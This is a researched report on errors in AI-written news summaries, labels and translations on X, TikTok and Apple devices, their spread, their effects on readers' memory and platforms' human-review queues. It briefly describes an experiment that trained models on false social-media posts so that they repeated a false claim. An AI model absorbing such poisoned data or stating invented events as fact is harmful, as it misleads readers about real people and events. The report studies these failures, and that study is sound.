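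An automatic check that compares the summary with the posts could easily miss the worst error, the false claim that Halden resigned. The check would find no support for "Tuesday evening", but it would find "Halden resigns" in post 4. A summary can match its sources and still be false if the sources are wrong. To catch this error, the platform would have to look outside the selected posts, for example at the minister's own account.

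X's real headlines from 2024 contain most of the same errors. AllSides, an American company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, collected several, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) described others:

| Headline on X | What lay behind it | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden endorses Donald Trump | Biden briefly wore a supporter's "Trump 2024" hat | Invented a meaning for a real event |
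| Head of the retailer Lowe's tells conservatives to shop at a rival | A doctored television screenshot | Used a false post |
| Biden mistakenly kisses another woman | Users' interpretation of a video that showed no kiss | Dropped the attribution |
| Biden has a medical emergency | Unconfirmed reports from anonymous sources | Dropped the doubt |
| The basketball player Klay Thompson vandalises houses with bricks | Apparently a joke | Took a joke literally |

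In basketball slang, a brick is a badly missed shot. The summary of Biden's supposed emergency included the word "unconfirmed", but its headline did not. Many people read only the headline, so a faithfulness test should score the headline separately from the text.

### X's trending stories

In 2020 X, then called Twitter, hired human editors to explain why topics were trending and to choose some of the posts shown with them. A year later, the news agencies AP and Reuters agreed to help the editors. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon laid off the editors, and the explanations disappeared (Mashable, *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel*, 2024).

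On 4 April 2024, X began rolling out a new version of its Explore page, with headlines and summaries written by Grok. One headline that day was "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", but there had been no strike. The story was plausible because Israel had bombed an Iranian diplomatic building in Syria earlier that week. Iran did fire missiles and drones at Israel nine days after the headline appeared.

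Mashable found that many accounts with blue check marks, which users can buy, had copied the same text about an attack. X displayed some of these posts and an unverified video of explosions beside the headline. Mashable inferred that the copied posts had made the topic trend and that Grok had then written it up as news. If so, the error began when the software counted copies as separate reports, and a more fluent summary would only have made the error more convincing.

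It is unclear how many people could see the headline. Mashable reported that X put Explore stories in the sidebar of its main page, which hundreds of millions of people used, but Quartz described the summaries as a feature for paying users. In May 2024 X announced personalised "Stories" by Grok for Premium subscribers, according to The Blaze's *X launches Stories feature*.

One of X's summary headlines reported that Narendra Modi had been "ejected" from India's government while he was still prime minister. In July 2024 another falsely reported that the former US president Jimmy Carter had died. X changed that headline after about an hour, but AllSides noted that the new version did not mention the mistake.

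Musk had wanted posts to be the main source. CJR cites the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's account of Musk's plan to have AI analyse large numbers of posts and continually update news summaries based on them. Such summaries can cover an event quickly when a witness posts before any reporter arrives. But false rumours also begin in posts, and the model has no simple way to distinguish a witness from somebody who claims to be one.

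A summary can also mislead without stating anything false. On 1 July 2025 the top story on Explore was "Jaguar's Sales Plunge After 'Woke' Rebranding". The summary linked a 97.5% fall in the carmaker's European sales to an unpopular advertising campaign. Jaguar had in fact stopped making cars while it prepared to sell only electric ones, as InsideHook's *How AI Helped Amplify a Falsehood About Jaguar's "Woke" Rebrand* explains. One post below the summary blamed the campaign and had more than 12.6 million views. The summary was probably faithful to posts like that one, so a check for unsupported claims would have passed it. A reviewer who knew the car industry would have checked how many cars Jaguar had left to sell.

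X still had the feature in September 2026, two and a half years after the Iran headline. Kobe Shimbun (2026), a Japanese newspaper, described it as one reason a piece of misinformation had spread on X. The AI summarised unverified trending posts, including posts connected with the phrase "all lies", in the style of news articles. It produced a succession of headlines and texts while the content kept changing.

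In 2016 contract news editors wrote short descriptions for Facebook's Trending list, and some former workers accused the team of suppressing conservative news. Facebook dismissed the editors that August and left most of the work to software. Within days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton.

Facebook had stopped publishing written descriptions, so this error came only from the choice of topic. Facebook still had some people reviewing topics, and it later said they had accepted this one because enough articles and posts discussed it. They should have checked whether the story was true. Facebook closed the Trending list in 2018.

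### TikTok's descriptions and Apple's alerts

Writing TikTok's AI overviews was a simpler task, because each one described a single video. Users began posting about the test in January 2026, and by late April many were sharing absurd results. An overview of a video of Charli D'Amelio, a dancer and one of TikTok's biggest stars, described it as a "collection of various blueberries with different toppings". Ada Derana reported that videos of the singers Shakira and Olivia Rodrigo also got strange descriptions.

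For other overviews, the model seems to have had very little information about the videos. One overview described a performance by two ballroom dancers as a person repeatedly hitting their head with a rubber chicken. Two others described a person repeatedly hitting their head with a hammer, though neither video showed tools or violence. When unrelated videos get nearly the same wrong description, a likely cause is that the software gave the model damaged images or none at all, or attached the result to the wrong video. TikTok said it had found the cause but did not reveal it.

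These errors were easy to spot, since anyone watching the video could see that it showed D'Amelio and not a bowl of fruit. They probably did less harm than a plausible error would have. If an overview of a minister's speech had reversed the minister's position, many viewers who skipped the speech would have believed it. Since May the feature has only suggested products, where mistakes do little harm.

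Apple's software summarised groups of iPhone notifications, including news alerts, and displayed the summaries as coming from the apps that sent the notifications. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary that falsely made it appear that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Apple was then preparing a software update, according to TechTarget's *Implications of Apple AI generating false news summaries*.

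Another Apple summary falsely attributed to *The New York Times* a report that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had been arrested. The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. A model can easily lose this distinction when it has to fit several stories into one line. Unlike X's software, Apple's summarised professional news alerts, so reliable input does not prevent this kind of error. Apple switched off the summaries on 16 January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 861*.

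### How often summaries are wrong

Neither X nor TikTok has published an error rate for its summaries. The closest measurements come from tests of chatbots that answer questions about the news. In one test in early 2025, the BBC told popular chatbots to use BBC articles where possible. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, more than half of the answers had significant problems, and about a fifth contained wrong facts, numbers or dates. The chatbots had also altered or invented more than a tenth of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

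The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a study called *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or wrong attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

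The 20% figure matters more to a head of government than the 45% figure, because an answer with a missing link can still be true. Neither figure measures the error rate of a platform's summaries. The chatbots could search for journalism, whereas X's summaries start from posts, so X's would tend to be worse. But a summariser has an easier task because it receives its sources, while a chatbot has to find them.

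In February 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review tested how well Grok identifies sources by giving it quotations from 200 news articles and asking for the publisher, date and web address of each article. Grok-3, then the newest version, identified the right article 21% of the time and got every detail right in only five cases. It never declined to answer, and 102 of its links led to error pages. Grok has changed a great deal since then, but the test shows why a list of sources under a summary should reassure readers only if somebody has checked that the sources exist.

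The newest test is also the closest to breaking news. From February 2026 the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) put neutral questions to several models just before publishing an article about a false claim, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Counting the models named in each of those 33 cases gives this table:

| Model | Cases with an error, out of 33 |
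|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact listed only the cases in which at least one model failed and did not give the total number of questions, so these figures are not error rates. Some models may also have received fewer questions than others. Grok's result still matters here because X uses Grok for its summaries. Grok accepted as real an AI-made video of Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, and an edited picture of the politician Andy Burnham.

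Google objected that Full Fact's test used outdated models through a service for developers, and said that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were presumably already online, so its results are weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered a few hours into the story. OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos. This objection is fair, because a platform's own software has the original file.

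Measuring X's summaries directly would be harder because their text changes. A false headline that lasts an hour, like the one about Carter, has about a 1 in 24 chance of appearing in a daily snapshot. X could solve this by publishing every version of each story with the times it appeared.

### Why a stronger model may not help

By late 2026 the best models are much stronger than the ones in these tests, and they would probably avoid many of the errors, such as misunderstanding a joke about bricks or turning a warrant into an arrest. But a platform may decide not to pay for them. Suppose a strong model costs 10 cents per summary and a weak one a tenth of a cent. Summarising 100 million new videos a day would then cost $10 million a day with the strong model and $100,000 with the weak one.

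Trending topics are less expensive to summarise than posts because there are so few of them. At the same invented prices, 5,000 topics with 20 versions each would cost $10,000 a day with the strong model. That is a small expense for text that millions of people may read, so price is hardly an excuse for a bad headline at the top of a platform's main page.

False posts are a harder problem, because even an excellent model may be unable to detect them. In *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact describes using Google Lens to search for stills from misleading videos. Google Lens identifies pictures and sometimes displays an AI overview above the results. For at least ten clips, the overviews gave false information or failed to identify that the footage was not real. In four cases they repeated false claims that had accompanied the clips on social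 media. One overview placed a crowd on Dover Beach in England, as posts about asylum seekers had, although the video appears to show a beach in Goa, India.

Google said the error came from the search results, which included social media posts with false captions, and that the overviews themselves rarely made things up. Google is probably right about the cause, but readers still saw an unknown user's claim presented as a statement by Google, without the name of the person who made it. A better model could have kept the attribution ("posts claim that this is Dover") even if it could not identify the beach.

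This problem is worse in the first minutes of a story, when summaries are most useful and there is the least to check them against. In Full Fact's 2026 test, every model that had wrongly accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window gave the right answer after the fact-check appeared. The models depended on somebody else checking the picture first, and a platform cannot count on that if it publishes its headline before reporters have finished their work.

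When a model rewrites a whole summary, it can replace a corrected error with a new one. Grok's first summary included the false claim that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had accused Britain of losing its "moral compass". A later version, generated after Full Fact's article appeared, left out that claim but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor. A reviewer's approval of one version therefore doesn't cover the next.

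### Warnings, corrections and withdrawal

X's main safeguard is a line of small print below each summary. In 2024 and 2025, X used it to warn readers that the story "may evolve over time" and added "Grok can make mistakes, verify its outputs". The warning is the same for every summary, so it does not help readers decide which ones to doubt. People who see only a headline in the sidebar may not see the warning.

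A more useful notice would vary with the story. "Based on 12 posts, no news reports found" would have given readers of the Iran headline a good reason to wait. X's software could easily count the posts, but it would need a list of news organisations to identify news reports.

Grok now places a link to Vote.gov, an official US government site, above its answers about elections. X added the link after the chief election officials of five US states wrote to Musk in August 2024 to demand changes, because Grok had repeatedly given false information about ballot deadlines. Readers can use the link to find the correct deadline, though Grok's answer may still be wrong. X could similarly place a ministry's or flood agency's latest post directly under the headline of any summary that names it.

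Corrections need to reach the people who saw the mistake. X could keep a note on the story ("An earlier version wrongly reported that Jimmy Carter had died"), as newspapers routinely do, and send it to everyone who had opened the false version. Silently replacing the text, as X does, is suitable for a story that has developed but not for one that was false from the start.

Withdrawing a feature stops its errors, but readers also lose whatever was useful about it. TikTok's viewers lost almost nothing because they could still watch the videos, and iPhone users could still read the full alerts. On X, the trending list would go back to unexplained words and names, which Twitter had originally hired editors to explain. X could instead withdraw the summaries only for certain subjects, such as reports that a named person has died, resigned or been arrested, or that one country has attacked another.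 Software can recognise most such headlines from their wording, and would have held back those about Carter, Modi and Tel Aviv.

An editor could then decide whether to release the headline. Suppose X had 200 such stories a day and each took five minutes to check against news agencies and official accounts. The checks would take about 17 hours, or two to three editors' shifts. If each story went through 20 versions, checking them all would take about 333 hours. X could avoid most of that work by locking the headline once an editor has approved it and asking for another check only when a new version from the model would change who did what.

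## How errors spread and what they do to readers

Correcting a headline changes only the copy the platform displays. By then some readers have saved the old version or quoted it elsewhere, and many more have believed it and moved on.

### Routes out of the platform

Many of the errors described above spread beyond the platform as screenshots. A screenshot preserves the false text after the platform has fixed it, and whoever takes it can crop out a warning, as happened with location labels in British Columbia. Once a label has changed, as the BJP account's did, readers can no longer check a screenshot against it to tell whether the screenshot is genuine or forged. A public log of withdrawn labels would let them check.

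A platform could also use the software that finds copies of debunked pictures to find screenshots of its own mistakes and add corrections to them. People would have to check the matches, because news reports and jokes about a mistake often contain the same screenshot. Copies in private messages or on other platforms would remain uncorrected.

News coverage spreads corrections as well as errors. In the cases above, journalists mostly wrote about a mistake after somebody had spotted it, and many people presumably heard of Siddaramaiah's "death" only from articles explaining that he was alive. The greater risk is that a reporter will quote a mistranslated statement as an official's own words because nobody has noticed the error.

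Political opponents have more reason to repeat an error than to check it. A BJP spokesman used a location label against the Congress party, and Israel's foreign ministry used one against a journalist in Gaza. Such accusations remain even if X later corrects the label.

Other AI systems can pick up an error from a live search, which may be how Grok came to present the rumour about the Homeland Security account as fact. They can also learn an error in training, which *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tested with Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires. In January 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and charged 24 people with deliberately lighting bushfires. Many posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson.

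The researchers trained three models on false posts, three on corrected posts and three on neutral posts, then asked all nine for a short news brief about the police update, without mentioning arrests. Briefs from models trained on the false posts gave figures of 13 and 183 arson arrests. A brief from one model trained on corrected posts said police had charged 14 people, which was closer but still wrong. A large commercial model trains on far more text, so a few false posts would probably influence it less.

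A summary of a trending topic can become its own source. If people repeat a false headline from X and the software selects their posts for the next version of the summary, Grok receives what look like independent reports of the event. X could prevent much of this by excluding posts that quote a summary or include an image of one.

### How many readers a correction reaches

Correcting a label or translation in place helps future readers but does nothing for people who have already scrolled past. If views per hour halve every *h* hours, the share of all views still to come after a delay of *t* hours is

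share still to come = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* = 6, a correction made after 24 hours (four half-lives) reaches 2^(−4), or about 6%, of the views. If the post gets 20 million views in total, 18.75 million show the error.

Posts that attract fact-checks take about six hours, on average, to reach half of their first 36 hours' reposts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) tracked reposts of 237,677 X posts for which users had written Community Notes. The average was 6.25 hours for posts with a displayed note and 5.75 hours for the others. Ordinary posts fade faster. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked views of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes.

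The most popular posts seem to keep drawing views for longer than either figure suggests. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of notes on 6,757 X posts from spring 2023. Without a note, the average post would have had 2.89 million views by 48 hours after the time its note appeared. The note prevented about 160,000 of those views, or 13.5% of the views that would have come after it appeared. About 1.18 million views, or 41% of the total, would therefore have come in those 48 hours.

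*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the median post got its first helpful note after 15.3 hours. Combining that delay with the 41% figure gives a half-life of about 12 hours. The estimate is rough because the two studies covered different posts and a few very popular ones can dominate an average.

| Correction after | Half-life 80 minutes | Half-life 6 hours | Half-life 12 hours |
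|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 89% | 94% |
| 6 hours | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| 24 hours | almost 0% | 6% | 25% |
| 48 hours | almost 0% | 0.4% | 6% |

A constant half-life also gets the shape of the decline wrong. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the rate of new views fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, which means quickly at first and then more and more slowly. About a third of tweets gained more than 10% in views between the first day and the third, although an 80-minute half-life would have left almost none to come. Comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, followed a similar curve in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). For a decline of this kind,

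share still to come = ln[(*T* + *c*) ÷ (*t* + *c*)] ÷ ln[(*T* + *c*) ÷ *c*]

where *T* is the time at which people stop viewing the post and *c* is a small constant that keeps the starting rate finite. Suppose half of the views come in the first six hours and all of them within a week. Then *c* is about 14 minutes, and 29% of the views are still to come after 24 hours. Even so, 71% would have shown the error.

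People find old YouTube videos through searches and recommendations. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) measured the half-life of video views in days and found that daily views rarely reached zero, even near the end of a 120-day period. A late correction to a label is therefore more useful on YouTube than on X.

Screenshots reduce the share of views that a correction reaches, because each new post has a new audience. If a post and a later screenshot of it each get 10 million views, a correction shown with 6% of the post's views and none of the screenshot's reaches 3% of the total.

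A faster correction helps, but the platform still has to contact people who already saw the error. X could do this for readers of a false summary. Facebook did something similar in April 2020, when it began showing messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on COVID-19 misinformation that it had since removed. Platforms generally record what they showed to whom, so they could also notify people who had only viewed a post.

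### A misleading summary and the memory of a car accident

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong AI summary can change what people remember of an event they had watched. The study used two animated clips, each about 25 seconds long. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The main difference is the road sign, which is a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign (the American "give way") in the other.

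Researchers first measured how well AI summarised the clips. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, producing 20 summaries. The researchers prompted the models to write at least 300 words of factual, neutral description without speculation, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The summaries omitted an average of 51.6% of the central details, and each contained 7 to 21 mistakes. Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, but ChatGPT must also have left out the collision at least nine times in ten. The test used only two very similar clips and one prompt, which is too little to give an error rate for video summaries in general.

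The memory experiment then went as follows:

1. Participants watched one of the two clips.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it and others that a person had.
3. They answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers. The critical question asked which sign the car had approached.

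Of the 331 people who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, a gap of 38.8 percentage points. The odds of a right answer were about six times as high after an accurate summary. Chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Participants remembered at least some of the clip, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or at night.

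Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that knowing AI had written the summary did not protect people, and neither did low trust in AI or familiarity with it. The disclaimer under X's summaries ("Grok can make mistakes") would therefore probably do little against this kind of error.

The experiment does not show that ordinary AI mistakes have the same effect. The researchers edited AI-written summaries to insert the wrong sign, and a missing collision might be easier to notice than a wrong sign. They also asked their questions in the same session as the summary. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found in 1978 that misleading information impaired memory more when people received it just before a test than when they received it straight after the event, so the timing may have made the effect larger.

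The gap also doesn't mean that 39% of people had lost a memory. Someone who never noticed the sign would probably pick the one in the summary, which would be right if the summary was accurate and wrong if it was misleading. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much of the effect comes from altered memories and how much from later text filling gaps in memory. The distinction hardly matters to an official whose position a summary has reversed, because readers end up believing the wrong thing either way.

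The closest equivalent on a social platform is a person who watches a minister's speech and reads a false summary of it the next day. Most readers of a trending headline have not seen the event, so they have no memory of it to alter and may accept a false claim more easily. However, participants knew they were in a study when they read their summary, while people on a feed often give a headline a second or two. The experiment also used a small, plausible error. A false statement that a well-known leader has died is easier to remember, but also much easier to check.

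In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or partly false. The false details damaged readers' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it. Telling people to look actively for errors largely worked as a safeguard, and so did letting them watch body-camera footage of the incident.

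If a platform wants people to review AI summaries, a reviewer who watches a speech in the morning and approves the summary from memory in the afternoon may come to believe its mistakes. Reviewers should keep the video open and look for specific errors.

Misleading AI text can also weaken true memories. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie* describes research in which people who got misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the real information they had read, and were less sure of what they did remember. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, talking to a misleading chatbot had a stronger effect than the other formats, though the researchers tested only immediate recall. If that holds on X, getting a false answer from Grok about a false headline could be worse than reading the headline alone.

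AI summaries can change readers' decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 83.7% of participants said they would buy a product after reading AI summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the reviews themselves. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier research by Govers and colleagues, which found that AI summaries made polarised social media threads look balanced. A government that uses such summaries to gauge public opinion could greatly underestimate how divisive a policy is.

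### What labels do to belief

Accurate warnings reduce engagement with misleading posts. When X tested Community Notes by showing them to some users and hiding them from others, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues put the fall at 62.0%. The studies' different methods and periods may explain part of the gap, and Chuai and colleagues found that the effect had grown since the programme began.

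Community Notes reduced reposts by 55.8% for accounts with more followers and by 69.2% for those with fewer. A two-word label such as "AI info" may have less effect because, unlike a note, it doesn't give reasons.

A false warning may persuade readers for the same reasons a true one does. Suppose every label lowers belief in a post by the same amount. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, where precision was 9%, about ten genuine posts lose credibility for each fake. At 89% precision, about eight fakes lose credibility for each genuine post. The case for warnings therefore depends heavily on their precision.

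Vague warnings can also make readers doubt accurate posts. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misinformation reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Labels on specific false headlines reduced belief in those headlines more than the general warning did. This is an argument against blanket notices like TikTok's COVID-19 labels.

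Pennycook and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, with 5,271 and 1,568 participants, in which they put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings reduced belief in the marked headlines and willingness to share them, but the unmarked false headlines gained credibility. The researchers called this the "implied truth" effect, because readers seemed to assume that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines and found them accurate.

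The assumption is reasonable only if a platform finds most of the fakes, and Instagram found far fewer in Indicator's latest audit.

In the second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed the implied truth effect. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice could help in a similar way if it is accurate. A platform that has wrongly labelled a genuine news photograph could also replace the label with a notice that the picture is real, because only deleting the label leaves people who remember it with no explanation.

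AI labels raise a separate problem, because whether a picture was made with AI doesn't determine whether the claim it illustrates is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) treats the two questions separately and cites research showing that most people correctly understand the term "AI-generated". But readers who understand the term can still doubt a true claim because of the label.

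Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The label "False" had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

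Later evidence partly supports this. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels most such studies use. Half the participants saw an article labelled as AI-generated and half saw it unlabelled. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. The paper also lists two 2023 studies that found no significant effect on credibility or quality.

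A wrong "AI info" label on a ministry's photograph would therefore probably reduce the photograph's credibility somewhat, though less than a wrong "altered photo" label would. These experiments mostly used text, and the effect may be larger for photographs, because people often share them as evidence that something happened.

### Which harms have happened

The evidence is strongest for harms that produce a public complaint and weakest for the ones people fear most:

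| Harm | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | Apologies from Facebook and Meta over translations about Xi Jinping and Siddaramaiah | Strong |
| False accusations | Location labels used against a journalist and rival parties; the arrest of a Palestinian worker after a mistranslation | Strong |
| Less belief in true posts | Experiments with warnings and AI labels | Moderate, but not measured for wrong labels on live platforms |
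| Diplomatic friction | Offensive or false translations of posts about Xi's visit to Myanmar and Modi's thanks to the Maldives | Weak: neither is known to have changed relations |
| Market moves | The fall in share prices after hackers used the AP's account in 2013 | Indirect: no platform wrote the text |
| Panic | The false headline about an attack on Tel Aviv | Very weak: no panic is known to have followed |
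| Violence | Attacks on phone masts by believers in a conspiracy theory | Very weak: the theory came from users |

The 2017 arrest of a private citizen is probably the most serious documented harm. Facebook's translation was only part of the cause, since the police acted without checking it. Most of the harms people fear would also require someone with power to act on a false text before checking it. A market move seems a more realistic danger than mass panic, because traders may act within seconds, while most people can compare a headline with other news.

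The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the feared harms are rare. If a family ignored a flood warning because of an AI label on the photograph, investigators might never learn that the label played a part. An error is easier to trace when one person relies on one answer. *New sources of inaccuracy* includes the case of an Air Canada customer who was misled by the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares and won a legal ruling against the company. The customer could show what the chatbot had written and what the error had cost. A reader harmed by a label on a feed would often have no copy of the label and no proof of having seen it.

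## How platforms choose which posts a person reviews

Ideally, a person would check each automatic decision before it takes effect, because a correction does little good once most readers have moved on. Platforms make far too many decisions for that. Meta attempted about 100 million enforcement actions on content every day, according to the Oversight Board's 2022 opinion *Meta's Cross-Check Program*. The Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. If each check took one minute, checking a day's actions would have taken about 208,000 eight-hour shifts. Meta's content reviewers, who numbered about 15,000 at the time, could have checked roughly 7% of the actions if they had done nothing else.

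### Ordering the queue

Reviewers work through a queue, and software sets the order. A sensible rule ranks each post by how much harm a minute of checking is likely to prevent:

priority = *p* × *V* × *s* ÷ *m*

Here *p* is the chance that the automatic text or decision is wrong, *V* the number of views still to come, *s* the severity of the error, and *m* the number of minutes the check takes.

Suppose the translation of a prime minister's post has a 1% chance of a serious error, and the post will get 5 million views. The expected number of views of a faulty translation is 50,000. For an ordinary user's post with a 50% chance of a translation error and 200 expected views, that number is only 100. If the errors are equally serious and the translations take equally long to check, the prime minister's post has 500 times the priority, even though the ordinary post's translation is 50 times as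 likely to be wrong.

Severity and checking time can change the order. In this invented example, a severity of 1 means embarrassment, 10 means that a government appears to have decided something it has not, and 100 means danger to life:

| Post | Chance of error | Views to come | Severity | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood agency's warning, translated | 5% | 40,000 | 100 | 2 | 100,000 |
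| Prime minister's policy speech, translated | 1% | 5,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Prime minister's holiday greeting, translated | 1% | 5,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 25,000 |
| Ordinary user's photograph, labelled as AI | 50% | 200 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

A person reviews the flood warning first, although it will reach less than a hundredth as many people as the prime minister's holiday greeting. If the platform ranked posts by views alone, the greeting would come first.

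Severity is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what the post means. A platform could approximate it with rules, such as giving a higher value to posts from emergency services and to translations containing words like "died" or "evacuate". Expected views are easier to estimate for a prime minister, whose posts usually get about the same number of views, than for an unknown user whose post suddenly becomes popular. The software therefore has to recalculate the review order as views come in.

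Platforms often estimate the chance of error from the system's own confidence score. If a translation model gives a wrong translation a high score, the post goes to the bottom of the review queue and nobody looks at it. Platforms can catch some of these errors by having people check posts at random, whatever their score.

### Before publication, before enforcement or after a complaint

A platform can publish an official's post at once and add the translation or label after a person approves it. Readers who need the translation quickly still have to wait, which is a serious drawback for a flood warning but not for a holiday greeting.

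In review before enforcement, software flags a post for removal or some other penalty, and a person has to confirm the decision before it takes effect. The post usually stays up in the meantime, so a mistaken flag doesn't take it down, but a dangerous fake can keep spreading.

Reviewing posts after users complain costs platforms the least because users find the errors. But few people who read a mistranslation can tell that anything is wrong, and platforms often respond to a complaint after the post has received most of its views.

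A complaint may also never reach a person who can fix the problem. In March 2025 a Facebook user shared a video that appeared to show a crowd in the Netherlands chanting for Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, who had just arrived there to face charges at the International Criminal Court. The footage came from a protest in Serbia. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* describes what happened next:

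1. A classifier flagged the original post, which got about 100,000 views, and Meta put it in the fact-checkers' queue.
2. The fact-checkers had too many posts to review and never reached it. Meta drops posts from this queue after seven days.
3. A user reported the reshared post. Meta did not prioritise the report for human review, and closed it.
4. The user appealed, and a human reviewer decided that the post should stay up.
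5. The Board took the case, Meta put the post back in the fact-checkers' queue, and again nobody rated it.

The Board agreed with the reviewer in step 4 that the post broke no rule that would justify removing it. But the post needed a "High Risk" label and, as with the Haifa video, nobody had passed it to Meta's policy teams. Human review can therefore fail even when the reviewer is right, because the reviewer can decide only whether to remove the post.

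Meta could have moved the post up the queue. It can mark a post as urgent, and during major events it uses keywords chosen by local specialists to collect related posts for fact-checkers. Meta did not treat Duterte's arrest as a major event, but the Board thought it should have. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but this one had a patriotic song added to the chanting. The Board also recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble debunked ones but are not similar enough for the software to copy the rating.

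Meta made the opposite error in Sri Lanka when it removed a Facebook post linking to a news article about a gunman who fired at a church. It decided the post broke its rules on violence and incitement, then restored it after the Oversight Board asked about the case, according to Meta's *Report on Violent Attack in Sri Lanka* (2025). Meta did not explain whether software or a person made the mistake. The Board takes very few of the cases users send it, so most people with the same problem cannot expect this remedy.

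### Meta's cross-check

Meta's cross-check system gives certain accounts and posts an extra review before the company acts against them. Meta built it to prevent wrong penalties, not wrong translations or summaries. *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (Horwitz, 2021), published in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the system covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

The Oversight Board's 2022 opinion describes two tracks:

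- Early Response Secondary Review uses lists of accounts, including those of governments, news organisations, celebrities and Meta's business partners. If a first check finds that a listed account's post breaks a rule, employees look at it again before Meta acts, sometimes at several levels.
- General Secondary Review, which Meta introduced in 2021, can cover a post by anyone. Software ranks flagged posts by the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, the chance that the flag is wrong and the predicted reach.

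The general track selects posts roughly as the formula above does. The list-based track selects them by author, so a business partner's harmless joke gets an extra review, while a campaigner's evidence of a massacre may not get one.

The Board found that decisions on posts from listed accounts took more than five days on average. The average was 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one case took 222 days. The posts generally stayed up in the meantime. Most posts have had nearly all their views by then, so such a delay has practically the same effect as taking no action.

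In 2019, for example, the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that 56 million people saw the material before Facebook removed it. The usual penalty was to disable the account, but Neymar kept his, and Meta later signed a deal with him to stream games.

The Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than human rights. Meta had not tracked whether the extra reviews made its decisions more accurate, even though the system was meant to prevent mistakes.

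The Board made 32 recommendations, including treating business partners separately from people whose speech matters to the public, reviewing posts faster, and hiding the most harmful posts while they await a decision. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part. It refused to publicly mark the accounts of protected officials, candidates and business partners, arguing that this would make them targets. The refusal makes it hard for outsiders to check whether Meta protects a government's ministers but not its opponents.

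### Fewer mistakes, and fewer reviewers

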